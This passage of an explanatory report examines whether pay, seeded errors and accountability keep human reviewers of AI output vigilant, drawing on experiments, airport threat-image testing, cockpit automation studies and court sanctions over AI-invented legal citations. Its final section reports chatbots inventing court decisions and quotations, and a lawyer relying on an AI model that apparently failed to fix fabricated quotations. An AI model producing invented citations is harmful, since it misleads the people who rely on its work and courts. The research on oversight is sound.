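| **Study 2: researchers explained the stakes once** | | | | |
| Correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| "I don't know" | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| **Study 3: reminder with every question** | | | | |
| Correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| "I don't know" | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| **Study 4: reminders, and the AI's answer always on screen** | | | | |
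| Correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |
| "I don't know" | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |

Without AI, stakes made no difference to the share of correct answers in Studies 3 and 4. Answering correctly depended on remembering the turtle, and about 27% seems close to the best this group could do. Access to the AI lowered scores far below that level, which means that some participants gave up answers they would otherwise have got right. Paying for accuracy recovered roughly a third of the loss. That third was due to lack of effort, or at least to unwillingness to think before accepting the advice.

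A reward for accuracy cannot make people hold back if they overestimate how accurate they are, which would explain why so few participants with AI said "I don't know" even with money at stake. Under this payment rule, an answer is worth giving if it has a better than even chance of being right. In Study 2, which measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, participants with both AI and stakes averaged 74, so they would have expected to gain by answering. But in Study 3, participants with AI and stakes got 16% of the questions right and 76% wrong, which by the payment rule comes to an average loss of 36 cents over six questions. They would have lost nothing by declining every time.

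The AI was always wrong, which also limits what the experiments can show about oversight. Ignoring its advice was always sensible, so the experiments can't distinguish participants who became more discerning from those who only became more suspicious. They also can't measure a false override rate, because there was no correct advice to reject. In Study 3, participants with stakes consulted the AI on 4.5 of the six questions, against 5.3 without stakes, so part of the improvement came from consulting it less often. Marcoccia and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether the results hold for an AI that is usually right. The experiments probably understate how well a working reviewer would do, since most reviewers have at least a file to consult and these participants had to rely on their memory of a film.

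In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Wharton researchers Shaw and Nave (2026) do include both right and wrong advice. They study "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Participants worked on puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. They could use a chatbot for most of the puzzles, and hidden instructions made it answer some correctly and others incorrectly.

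In their third experiment, 238 of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer. They also learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had got it right. The other 212 received no bonus and no feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, when they consulted the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |
| False override rate, when they consulted the chatbot | 12.4% | 7.8% |
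| Puzzles solved with a faulty chatbot available | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Puzzles solved with an accurate chatbot available | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Puzzles solved with no chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |

Participants in the bonus group caught more errors and rejected fewer correct answers, so they were better at telling wrong answers from correct ones. By the formula *f*/(*c* + *f*) from the first section, the AI error rate above which review helps fell from about 38% to about 16%. Both figures are slightly too low, because some people who rejected a wrong answer then gave another wrong one. The drop is large, but review at these rates would still add more errors than it removed if the AI were wrong in 5% of cases.

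The bonus raised performance across the board but did not protect people from bad advice. The bonus group solved 64% of the puzzles that came without a chatbot but only 46% of those with a faulty one. This gap of 19 percentage points is wider than the other group's gap of 12 points.

Shaw and Nave combined the money with feedback, so their experiment cannot show how much either contributed. Feedback is powerful because it shows participants within seconds that the chatbot has misled them. A study of much larger payments suggests that the money mattered less. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues gave the Cognitive Reflection Test and other reasoning problems to 1,236 college students in Nairobi, without any AI. Some students could earn standard laboratory payments and others a hundred times as much, which was more than a month's income. The larger payments improved performance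 very slightly or not at all. If a month's income does so little, twenty cents and a lottery ticket are unlikely to explain the 22-point rise in accuracy on puzzles solved without a chatbot. The comparison is rough because the populations and the exact problems differed.

Reviewers rarely get this kind of feedback at work. A caseworker who wrongly approves the denial of a benefit may never hear about it, and a doctor may learn of a missed diagnosis months later. The experiment therefore probably overstates what pay alone would achieve in such jobs. Its results are more encouraging for workplaces that can promptly tell reviewers which decisions were wrong.

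### Size, visibility and chance of winning

Differences in how the experiments paid also help explain the results. In the emissions study, one participant in ten won £0.75, so the offer was worth an average of 7.5 pence for ten tables, or less than a penny each. In the maze study, participants could earn 50 cents for a single correct answer. A participant who cared only about money had a reason to trace a difficult route but little reason to reread the emissions rules.

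The emissions bonus also went only to the top tenth of participants, and nobody knew what score that required. Catching one more error earned nothing unless it lifted a participant into that group. Beck and colleagues suspect that some participants did not think they could win. Ho and colleagues found that the level of quality needed to earn a bonus made little difference to how well the bonus worked. This counts somewhat against that explanation, although people can aim at a fixed standard more easily than at a rank among strangers.

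The visibility of the stakes seems to matter as well. When Marcoccia and colleagues mentioned the stakes once, at the start of Study 2, the share of "I don't know" answers among people with AI rose only from 1% to 2%. With a reminder beside every question, in Study 3, it rose from 2% to 8%. The reminders may not explain the whole increase, because Study 3 also stopped asking participants how confident they were, a question that may have encouraged guessing. People can lose sight of real stakes in the same way. An official who knows that a wrong decision could make a family lose its home may not be thinking about that while approving the sixtieth file of the day.

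A bonus also did not significantly raise accuracy among the Google DeepMind raters in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), and nothing above is a reason to treat null results as unusual or suspect.

### From a few cents to a career or a life

A null result for a small bonus does not show that reviewers would ignore a threat to their careers or to someone's life. A person who reasonably decides that a fraction of a penny is not worth a minute's thought might still think for an hour if a patient could die. Many professionals also care about the people their decisions affect, and a bonus cannot reproduce that concern.

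A less obvious reason is that a ten-minute experiment tests only how much effort people will make with the abilities they already have. Over a career, high stakes can also change those abilities. A hospital may train its staff because mistakes are dangerous, and a reviewer who fears a serious error may study the system's weak points or ask a colleague for help. After a year, reviewers who make the effort may be able to avoid errors that they couldn't have avoided on the first day, however hard they tried. A short experiment would miss this effect however large the bonus.

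A positive result is no easier to extend to higher stakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues compared only two sums of money, so we cannot tell from their results whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or reverses as the sum rises. There is good reason to expect it to level off. Suppose an AI system makes 100 errors, of which a careful reviewer could catch only 60. If a bonus raises the number caught from 30 to 45, higher stakes could add at most 15 more. If a different system's errors were mostly too subtle for the reviewer, the same person might never catch more than 20. The size of the effect depends on the mix of errors, which experimenters usually choose themselves.

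The Nairobi experiment is the best evidence here on the effect of large payments. The students who could earn more than a month's income took 40% longer to respond, so they evidently tried harder, but Enke and colleagues found that very high stakes did not come close to eliminating any of the four biases they tested. One of these was anchoring, in which a number people have just seen shifts their own estimate towards it. An AI's suggestion may affect a reviewer in a similar way. But the students had no AI advice to reject, and a reviewer who can open the original file can use extra time to improve their answer. The result is a reason to doubt that high stakes alone eliminate automation bias, but it is much weaker evidence that they have no effect on it.

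Higher stakes could even lower the catch rate, depending on which mistakes the reviewer is penalized for. Let *q* be the chance that an output is wrong, *M* the reviewer's penalty for missing an error, and *F* the penalty for a false override. The expected penalty is *qM* for accepting the output and (1 − *q*)*F* for overriding it. To minimize the expected penalty, a reviewer should override when *q* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*).

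If both mistakes are penalized equally, the reviewer should override whenever the output is more likely wrong than right. Multiplying both penalties by a thousand doesn't change this threshold, though it gives the reviewer more reason to investigate. But if an office punishes a false override nine times as severely as a missed error, the reviewer should override only when the output is more than 90% likely to be wrong, and so will let through outputs that are probably wrong. Bonuses for accuracy usually treat the two mistakes alike, as in the maze, emissions and puzzle experiments, but many employers punish one more severely than the other.

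## Paying for vigilance when errors are rare

If an AI system errs once in a thousand cases, 999 of every thousand checks find nothing. Several researchers have modeled a reviewer who knows this and weighs the effort of a check against its expected reward. Their models suggest why a bonus that works in an experiment with frequent errors might fail in a job where errors are rare.

### When a check is not worth making

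The reviewer in *When Thinking Pays Off* can either accept the AI's answer or set it aside and solve the case alone. A right final answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving the case takes effort worth λ. P_AI is the chance that the AI is right, and P_H is the chance that the person is right after making the effort. On average, accepting is worth P_AI·γ − (1 − P_AI)·β, and solving is worth P_H·γ − (1 − P_H)·β − λ. The reviewer therefore does at least as well by accepting whenever

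P_AI ≥ P_H − λ/(γ + β).

If reviewing took no effort, the reviewer would defer only to an AI at least as accurate as themselves. Because it does take effort, they will defer to a less accurate AI, and the accuracy they require drops most when little money depends on the answer.

Suppose the reviewer would be right 90% of the time, the AI is right 85% of the time, and solving a case takes effort worth 1p to the reviewer. If a right answer pays 6p more than a wrong one, the bar for accepting the AI's answer is an accuracy of 0.90 − 0.01/0.06, or about 0.73. The AI is above that bar, so the reviewer accepts its answer, since solving the case would add only 0.3p to the expected pay. If the difference in pay is £10, the bar rises to 0.899 and the reviewer solves the case. The reviewer switches from accepting to solving when the difference passes 20p.

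Higher stakes give people more reason to check, but checking usually takes more effort in high-stakes work too. A caseworker might need 20 minutes to read a file properly. If that time is worth £5 to them, checking becomes worthwhile when they personally stand to gain or lose £100, instead of 20p. The family's potential loss enters the formula only if the caseworker cares about it.

The bar also never rises above P_H, so even the highest stakes would not make this reviewer question an AI that is more accurate than they are. That is sensible if the only alternative is to start from scratch. But most real reviewers can do better by comparing the AI's answer with the evidence and keeping it if it holds up.

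### Paying people to work alone

The researchers' remedy was a bonus, θ, for people who solve a case alone and get it right, which changes the bar to P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β). In the example, a bonus of about 1.1p cancels the effect of effort and returns the bar to 0.90.

They tested the idea on 180 people from Prolific, who had five minutes to name the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs. Each photograph came with the AI's label and a rough indication of its confidence. Participants could accept the label, or move to a screen that hid it and choose from 16 categories. Everyone received £1 and could earn up to £1.80 more.

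| Group | Pay for a right answer | Followed the AI | Accuracy | Photographs finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 6p | 50.5% | 64.3% | 25.4 |
| Bonus on every photograph | 3p, plus 3p if solved alone | 13.0% | 63.2% | 26.9 |
| Bonus only when the AI was unsure | 3p, plus 6p if solved alone | 19.9% | 65.3% | 23.6 |

The bonuses greatly reduced the share of AI answers that people accepted, yet accuracy changed by only about one percentage point, partly because many people only pretended to work alone. In the group with a bonus on every photograph, participants chose to solve the task and then submitted the AI's label at a rate of 45%. Some of these matches were honest, since the rate was 17% in the group with no bonus. But several participants admitted pretending to solve the task for the money.

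The formula predicts this. With a 3p reward, a 3p bonus and effort valued at a penny, the accuracy threshold is about 147%. No AI can reach that, so it always pays to claim to have solved the case, and remembering a label for two seconds is easier than solving it.

The bonus that appeared only when the AI was unsure helped more. It raised accuracy from 49.9% to 57.3% on photographs that people tend to judge better than the AI, but it also slowed people down. Multiplying accuracy by photographs finished gives about 15 correct answers per person with this bonus and about 16 with no bonus.

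All three groups could earn the same maximum, so the experiment did not test whether higher stakes reduce overreliance. Higher stakes did reduce it in the maze study in the previous section. This experiment's more useful lesson for oversight is that an employer who pays for visible signs of checking, such as minutes spent on a file, is likely to get those signs but not necessarily better checking.

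### The contracting paradox

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton business school, study how these incentives change as the AI improves. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's publication, they argue that the fewer errors an AI makes, the more it costs to keep someone looking for them. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox. An organisation may rationally delay adopting the AI, drop the reviewer and accept occasional failures, or even choose a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged.

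Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. Their reviewer starts from the AI's output and looks for errors in it, which is closer to real oversight than solving each case from nothing. In the simplest version, effort *e* runs from 0 to 1, the catch rate equals *e*, and effort costs the reviewer *e*²/2, so each extra bit of attention is harder than the last. The AI errs with probability *p*. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the reviewer misses it, so it is right with probability 1 − *p*(1 − *e*). If the employer pays *R* for each right output, the reviewer's expected gain is

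*R*[1 − *p*(1 − *e*)] − *e*²/2.

A little more effort raises expected pay at the rate *pR* and cost at the rate *e*. The reviewer stops adding effort when the two rates are equal, at *e* = *pR*.

Half effort therefore requires *R* = 0.5/*p*, which is 10 when the AI errs in 5% of cases and 500 when it errs in 0.1%. Suppose half effort costs the reviewer 25p per file in time and tedium. One unit of *R* is then worth £2, so the employer must pay £20 for each correct output at the higher error rate and £1,000 at the lower one. Nearly all of the £1,000 is wasted, because a reviewer who approves everything unread still collects £999 per file on average, and half effort adds only 50p to that.

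Yin, Su and Li prove that under any linear payment for accuracy, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the error rate. Random spot checks don't help, because nearly all the outputs checked are correct. Nonlinear rules, such as a prize for reaching an accuracy target, may slow the growth, but they show that the pay still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

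These results assume that pay can't be negative and that the payment rule stays the same as the AI improves. An employer might be able to avoid either assumption. A wage of 75p per file with a £1,000 fine for each missed error would give the reviewer the same reason to check, and on average the wage would just cover the fines and the effort. Or, once the error rate fell to 0.1%, the employer could switch to paying about £1,650 for every batch of 1,000 files without an error. By the same arithmetic, this would also sustain half effort, at an average cost of about £1 per file.

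Neither solution is easy in practice. Few people would take a job in which missing one error costs them £1,000, and the employer would have to find out which outputs were wrong, which is what it hired the reviewer to do.

The model also overstates how much reviewers help, because it assumes that their effort corrects wrong outputs and never makes right ones wrong. This sets the false override rate to zero. As in the first section's example, even a false override rate of 4% makes review harmful when the AI rarely errs, and paying reviewers to be more suspicious would then add more errors.

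### Seeded errors

Yin and colleagues' solution is for the employer to deliberately show the reviewer a wrong output in a share ρ of cases and pay a bonus *b* for each one the reviewer corrects, instead of relying on the AI's natural errors. They call these cases sentinel tasks, and a more general name is seeded errors. Extra effort now raises expected pay at the rate ρ*b*, so the reviewer chooses *e* = ρ*b*, which no longer depends on *p*.

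If the employer plants errors in 5% of files, getting the reviewer to work at half effort takes a bonus of 10 units, or £20, for each planted error caught. The reviewer catches half of them, so the bonus costs an average of 50p per file.

| AI error rate | Pay per right output that sustains half effort | Average seed bonus per file for the same effort |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | £20 | 50p |
| 1% | £100 | 50p |
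| 0.1% | £1,000 | 50p |

The employer also has to create the seeded errors and pay people to review files whose answers it already knows. The bonus should go only to reviewers who supply the right answer, because otherwise a reviewer could collect it every time by rejecting everything.

Yin and colleagues suggest two sources of seeded errors. An employer can alter the AI's output, which is easy to do on a large scale but may produce errors that look unlike the AI's own. It can also reuse real mistakes that people have corrected. These look authentic, but they exclude the mistakes nobody noticed, which are the most important ones to test.

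Whichever method the employer uses, a reviewer's effort on an ordinary file depends on how likely they think it is to be a seed. If reviewers learn to recognise most seeds and put the chance that an ordinary-looking file is a seed at 1% instead of 5%, their effort on it falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If they can recognise every seed, their effort falls to zero. Yin and colleagues tested their scheme only in simulations with an assumed reviewer, so they did not measure how well people spot seeds.

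### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports have used seeded threats for more than two decades. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) described threat image projection, a new system from the US aviation regulator that inserts fake guns and other threats into X-ray images of real bags and records whether screeners notice. Officials hoped it would make screeners more diligent. Screeners have the same problem as a reviewer of a very good AI system, because almost every bag is harmless.

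The largest dataset comes from a European airport, where 728 screeners saw almost 1.2 million inserted threats between 2015 and 2019. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed it in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*. The system put a threat into 2.9% of bags and gave feedback as soon as a screener reported something suspicious. EU rules require extra training for screeners who score below a threshold on such tests, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

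The airport also ran covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more of the inserted threats did better in these tests too, with the odds of passing rising by nearly half for each standard deviation in their score on inserted threats. An employer can therefore use inserted threats to help identify the better screeners, but they are less reliable for estimating how good screeners are. Screeners passed 79% of the covert tests, which is lower than their catch rate for inserted threats, so an employer who quoted that catch rate as the safeguard's real one would be overstating it.

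The score on inserted threats rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become more skilled or more familiar with the images. Familiarity is plausible because the average screener saw 345 inserted threats every six months, or about 2,800 over the whole period. These came from two libraries of about 1,000 images each, and the airport replaced only about a tenth of the images each year.

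Judging an individual this way also takes many seeds. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for someone, meaning that at least 80% of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. Reaching that level took an average of 214 inserted threats per screener, or more than 7,000 bags at the airport's seeding rate. Screeners get through bags quickly, but someone who reviewed 40 benefit files a day would need about nine months to review that many files.

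Screeners sometimes say they spot an inserted threat because it looks fake. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, tested how much this matters by showing 83 professional screeners 600 X-ray images with and without the inserted threat. In about one image in six, the threat lay at an odd angle to its surroundings, as when a bomb was tilted but the laptop and belt in the tray lay straight. Screeners found these threats more easily, but the researchers estimate that the airport's miss rate would have been only slightly higher without the flaw, at 12.8% instead of 11.7%.

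A bigger problem was that the system sometimes put threats into uncluttered bags, while a terrorist would presumably choose a cluttered one. When Riz à Porta and colleagues left out the simpler bags, the detection rate was about ten percentage points lower. This suggests that in AI oversight, seeded errors may mislead an employer more because they are easy to find than because they are recognisable as fakes, though a fake-looking sentence in an AI's report could be easier to spot than a tilted bomb.

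These results don't establish that inserted threats make screeners more vigilant, which was the point of introducing them. Buser and colleagues had no comparison group that worked without inserted threats and no usable record of false alarms, so the catch rate could have risen partly because screeners stopped more bags of every kind. There is still reason to expect some benefit, because people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the low-prevalence effect), and inserted threats make targets more common. FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013) reports that participants in a simulated surveillance task missed about 45% of threats when only two appeared in two hours. It also reports a researcher's suggestion that guards could improve through repetition.

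But seeded errors do not keep people alert indefinitely. Detection tends to decline the longer a person watches for rare events, an effect known as the vigilance decrement. A newsletter from the Swiss research centre CASRA (2018) cites a study of working checkpoints in which detection of inserted threats fell after ten minutes when the workload was high.

### Fact-checkers and a confident AI

A reviewer who weighs effort against reward should also work less on the cases where the AI seems surest. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) observed this directly in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They asked 1,501 people to each judge whether 30 statements from Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each statement was true. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and greater accuracy improved their chance of winning $20. The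 estimates came from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in 2024. The researchers had adjusted them so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were in fact true.

Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%. The models predict this drop. But if participants were saving effort by deferring to the AI, they should have followed its estimates, and they often didn't. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it.

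Agarwal and colleagues trace this mainly to overconfidence. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. In the acceptance rule from *When Thinking Pays Off*, someone who overestimates P_H sets the bar for the AI too high, whereas reluctance to spend effort lowers it. People can evidently check too little and then also overrule the AI too much. Checking less did little harm here because it only slightly reduced the quality of the participants' own information.

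That is only mildly reassuring about oversight. The experiment measured accuracy over all statements, but a safeguard depends on how often people catch the AI's confident mistakes. Participants also learned the right answer after every statement, and they would have been wrong about 27% of the time if they had always followed the AI. They therefore had far more reminders that the AI could fail than someone reviewing a system that errs once in a thousand cases.

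The researchers recommend letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and sending the rest to people. They predicted this would raise accuracy to 75.1%, from 73.5% when people decided every case with the AI's help. In a follow-up experiment, their predictions for five such policies were all within 1.6 percentage points of the results. The policy avoids paying for vigilance where it is most expensive, but it means nobody checks the cases where the AI is confident and wrong. An organisation can accept that if those errors are about as harmful as any others, but not if it hired reviewers to prevent one rare disaster.

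Better AI further weakens the case for human review, at least when judged by average accuracy. Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from mid-2026, and found that the best mix of people and AI was negligibly more accurate than the AI alone.

### Conscience and fear of blame

In these models, reviewers care only about money and effort. Many professionals also have a conscience, and its effect on their effort depends on what troubles them. If a reviewer cares about the people whom errors would harm, and values each catch at *V*, effort becomes *p*(*R* + *V*), which still shrinks as the AI improves. But a reviewer may also dislike signing a file they haven't read, whether or not it contains an error. If avoiding that feeling is worth *d* per unit of effort, effort becomes *pR* + *d*, which never falls below *d* however good the AI gets.

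Knowledge at Wharton warns that professional norms alone are not enough to sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Whether they are enough depends on the size of *d* and on how well it lasts through years of checking files that contain no errors. A short task for people recruited online can't measure either, and probably understates *d* for a nurse or a judge.

Fear of blame works like the fine in the earlier example. If a missed error comes to light with probability *s* and then costs the reviewer *L*, effort is *psL*. If an AI errs in 0.1% of cases and one missed error in ten comes to light, half effort requires a loss of £10,000. Losing a job or a licence costs most professionals more than that. The threat of dismissal could therefore in principle sustain vigilance that no affordable bonus would, but experimenters cannot impose such stakes on participants.

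The calculation assumes that the reviewer gives full weight, on every file, to a chance of at most one in ten thousand. Someone who has never seen a colleague punished for a missed error may treat that chance as zero. The calculation also assumes that the office blames people only for missed errors, not for delays or wrong overrides.

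## Holding the reviewer accountable: cockpit simulations and court filings

Experimenters cannot threaten to fire participants, but they can warn them that they will have to explain their decisions afterwards. In the 1990s, psychologists studying cockpit automation measured automation bias in simulated flights, then tried such a warning as a remedy.

### Missed events and wrong instructions

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the central experiment in 1999. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, 80 students took part for course credit. Each spent just over an hour at a screen, using a joystick to keep a circle on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them had a computer aid that announced these events and told them what to press. The researchers told this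 group that the aid could fail but that the map and gauges were always right.

The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events and gave wrong instructions on six others. Missing an event that the aid did not announce is an omission error, and following a wrong instruction is a commission error.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Events missed, out of the 6 the aid did not announce | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
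| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | n/a |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The figures for missed events are the best evidence of automation bias here, because both groups faced the same six events. Students without the aid almost always noticed them, so the events were not hard to see. Students with the aid evidently looked at the gauges less often.

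The aid still improved performance overall, but the students did little to improve on the aid. Someone who obeyed it blindly would have got 88 events right, and the students who had it averaged 88.7. They made up for about 5.6 of its 12 failures, a catch rate of 47%, and went wrong on about five of the 88 events it handled correctly. By the formula in the first section, review at those rates helps only if the aid errs more than about 11% of the time, and this one erred 12% of the time. (Many of the five were probably slips made while steering, and not deliberate overrides.)

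On average, the students thought the aid gave correct instructions 82% of the time, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in the aid does not explain these results. But students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for watching the instruments made more errors of both kinds.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes. According to Aviation Today's *Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots in one set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although the researchers had reminded them that five other indicators would show a real fire. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs of fire, so they were not shutting it down as a precaution.

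Skitka tested remedies on another 144 students. Neither adding a second crew member to help watch the instruments nor displaying the word "Verify" with each of the aid's instructions made a significant difference. Training that explained the two kinds of error did help. Students who received it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training and 3.31 after training that only told them they must verify everything. This result gives some support to the AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. However, students with this training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and they did not miss significantly fewer unannounced events.

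### What people expect to have to justify

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick used the same kind of simulated flight to test whether accountability would reduce these errors. They told different groups of students that they would have to justify their overall performance, the accuracy of their responses, their speed or their steering. A comparison group had nothing to justify. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors, but those accountable for speed or steering did not.

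Distrust alone can't explain the drop in omission errors. A student who distrusts the aid may reject more of its instructions, but will notice an event the aid doesn't announce only by looking at the gauges. So these students were probably checking the gauges more.

The results for speed and steering are a warning to employers, because people seem to attend to whatever they will have to explain. A benefits office may tell its caseworkers that they are responsible for correct decisions, but if managers ask only about the backlog, the caseworkers are in practice accountable for speed.

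Little other research has tested accountability with automation. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies, the one from 2000 and Shah and Bliss's *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*. Shah and Bliss had 52 students try to identify enemies in a simulated combat task. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

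Wilkins points out that nobody knew how long such effects last, and that in earlier experiments a researcher who seemed to have authority was present. Both are reasons to think the experiments overstate the effect of accountability at work. People probably pay closer attention when they expect an interview within the hour than when they might be audited next year. But the experiments could also understate the effect, because a student risks only embarrassment in the interview, while an employee may lose a job.

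### Pilots who already felt accountable

In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the same approach on professional airline pilots, who flew simulated flights in computerised cockpits. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But when the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation checked it more often and made fewer errors.

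Imposed accountability is a demand from someone else, such as the announcement of an interview. Felt accountability is a person's own sense that they must answer for what they do. An announcement can create that sense in a student who arrived without it. Airline pilots already have licences to protect and regular tests to pass, so those inclined to feel accountable probably did so before the experiment began, and a researcher's interview could add little.

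If that explanation is right, the student experiments overstate how much a new duty to justify decisions would change the behaviour of doctors, judges or other professionals who already answer for their work. Making pilots feel more accountable would not necessarily reduce their errors. Mosier and colleagues found the link between the two only after their planned comparison had shown no difference, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more, without one causing the other.

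### Before the decision and for the process

Accountability takes too many forms for there to be one answer to whether it works. Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, define it by who must answer to whom, for what, under what rules and with what consequences. The standard review, by Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock in 1999, concluded that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thought mainly when people learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to answer to an audience whose views they don't know. That audience must also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and about how people reached the decision.

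Timing matters because people who expect to be questioned look for weaknesses in their reasoning while they can still change their minds. Someone who learns of the questions after committing to a decision has more reason to defend it, and may search only for evidence in its favour. The audience's views also matter. A reviewer who knows that the boss likes the AI system can satisfy the boss by agreeing with the system, but a reviewer who cannot guess the boss's view has to prepare for objections from either side.

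These conditions are hard to meet. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. They can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising professionals, accountability raised participants' confidence in their predictions whether or not the predictions were right.

People can be held accountable for how they reached a decision (process accountability) or for how it turned out (outcome accountability). Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, review experiments in which people accountable for the process searched for more information and judged probabilities better. One explanation is that people accountable for outcomes are under pressure to be right but get no guidance on how, and the stress makes their thinking more rigid. Outcome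 accountability also punishes bad luck. A reviewer who checks a file properly may still approve it wrongly because the evidence was misleading, while a colleague who never opened it may be right.

However, Patil and colleagues doubt that the advantage of process accountability carries over to real organisations. Participants in the experiments usually did not know which procedures their questioners would approve of, so they had to think of a defensible one. Employees generally know what is expected and can follow the procedure without thinking. An office that asks reviewers to tick a box marked "I have considered the evidence" is using a form of process accountability that these experiments did not test. Researchers also tended to promise a respectful interview to participants judged on process but only a bonus to those judged on outcomes, so part of the difference may come from how well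 participants felt they were treated.

Either kind of accountability may also make people more or less suspicious without making them better at telling errors from correct outputs. Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about intelligence analysts who look for threats.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Lawyers who use AI to write court documents face penalties that no experimenter could impose. Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, with names and quotations. A lawyer who files a document in a US federal trial court certifies that its legal claims rest on a reasonable inquiry, so the lawyer is the human reviewer of anything an AI system contributed. Anyone with access to a legal database can check in a few minutes whether a case exists. Whether a lawyer catches an invented case therefore depends far more on effort than on ability, the two limits discussed earlier for the maze and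 emissions experiments.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions about material invented by AI, *AI Hallucination Cases*, listed 1,455 decisions in May 2026. By 10 October it listed 2,184, including 1,492 from US courts, according to *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026), an analysis of the database by the legal AI company Vaquill. About 587 of the US decisions involved lawyers, and most of the rest involved people representing themselves. The US decisions involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. In Britain, a barrister's list reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October, according to Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

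When US courts order a payment, the median is $3,000 by Vaquill's count. Some penalties are much heavier:

| Case | What happened | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Lawyers filed decisions that ChatGPT had invented, then stood by them | $5,000 |
| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) | A lawyer had ChatGPT "enhance" briefs and did not read the results; 21 of 23 quotations from cases in the opening brief were false | $10,000 |
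| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky* (2025–26) | Three briefs cited 15 cases that did not exist | $110,204, mostly the other side's legal fees; the court also dismissed the claims |
| *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026) | Lawyers did not check the citations in briefs that law graduates had written; one repeatedly denied that anyone had used AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |
| *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026) | Lawyers on both sides cited invented cases | Fines of $1,000 to $3,500; two lawyers barred from the district for two years |

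These cases show that liability does not guarantee checking, even when the check is easy and the reviewer knows the rules. Even a specific warning sometimes fails to prompt a check. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a lawyer whose clerk had found fabricated quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked the AI model Claude to correct them, believed that it had, and filed the brief without reviewing it. The judge fined the lawyer $1,000 and ordered a three-hour course.

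That lawyer's belief helps explain why penalties can fail. Suppose a lawyer thinks there is a 1% chance that a brief contains an invented case, and a 50% chance that someone will notice if it does. A $3,000 fine then has an expected cost of $15, which is less than most lawyers charge for a few minutes' work, and even a $110,000 penalty has an expected cost of only $550. For someone who is certain that the AI is right, the expected cost is zero however large the penalty. Damage to the lawyer's reputation is a further deterrent, but a lawyer who expects no error will discount that too. A warning that raised the lawyer's estimate from 1% to 20% would increase the expected cost more than doubling the fine would.

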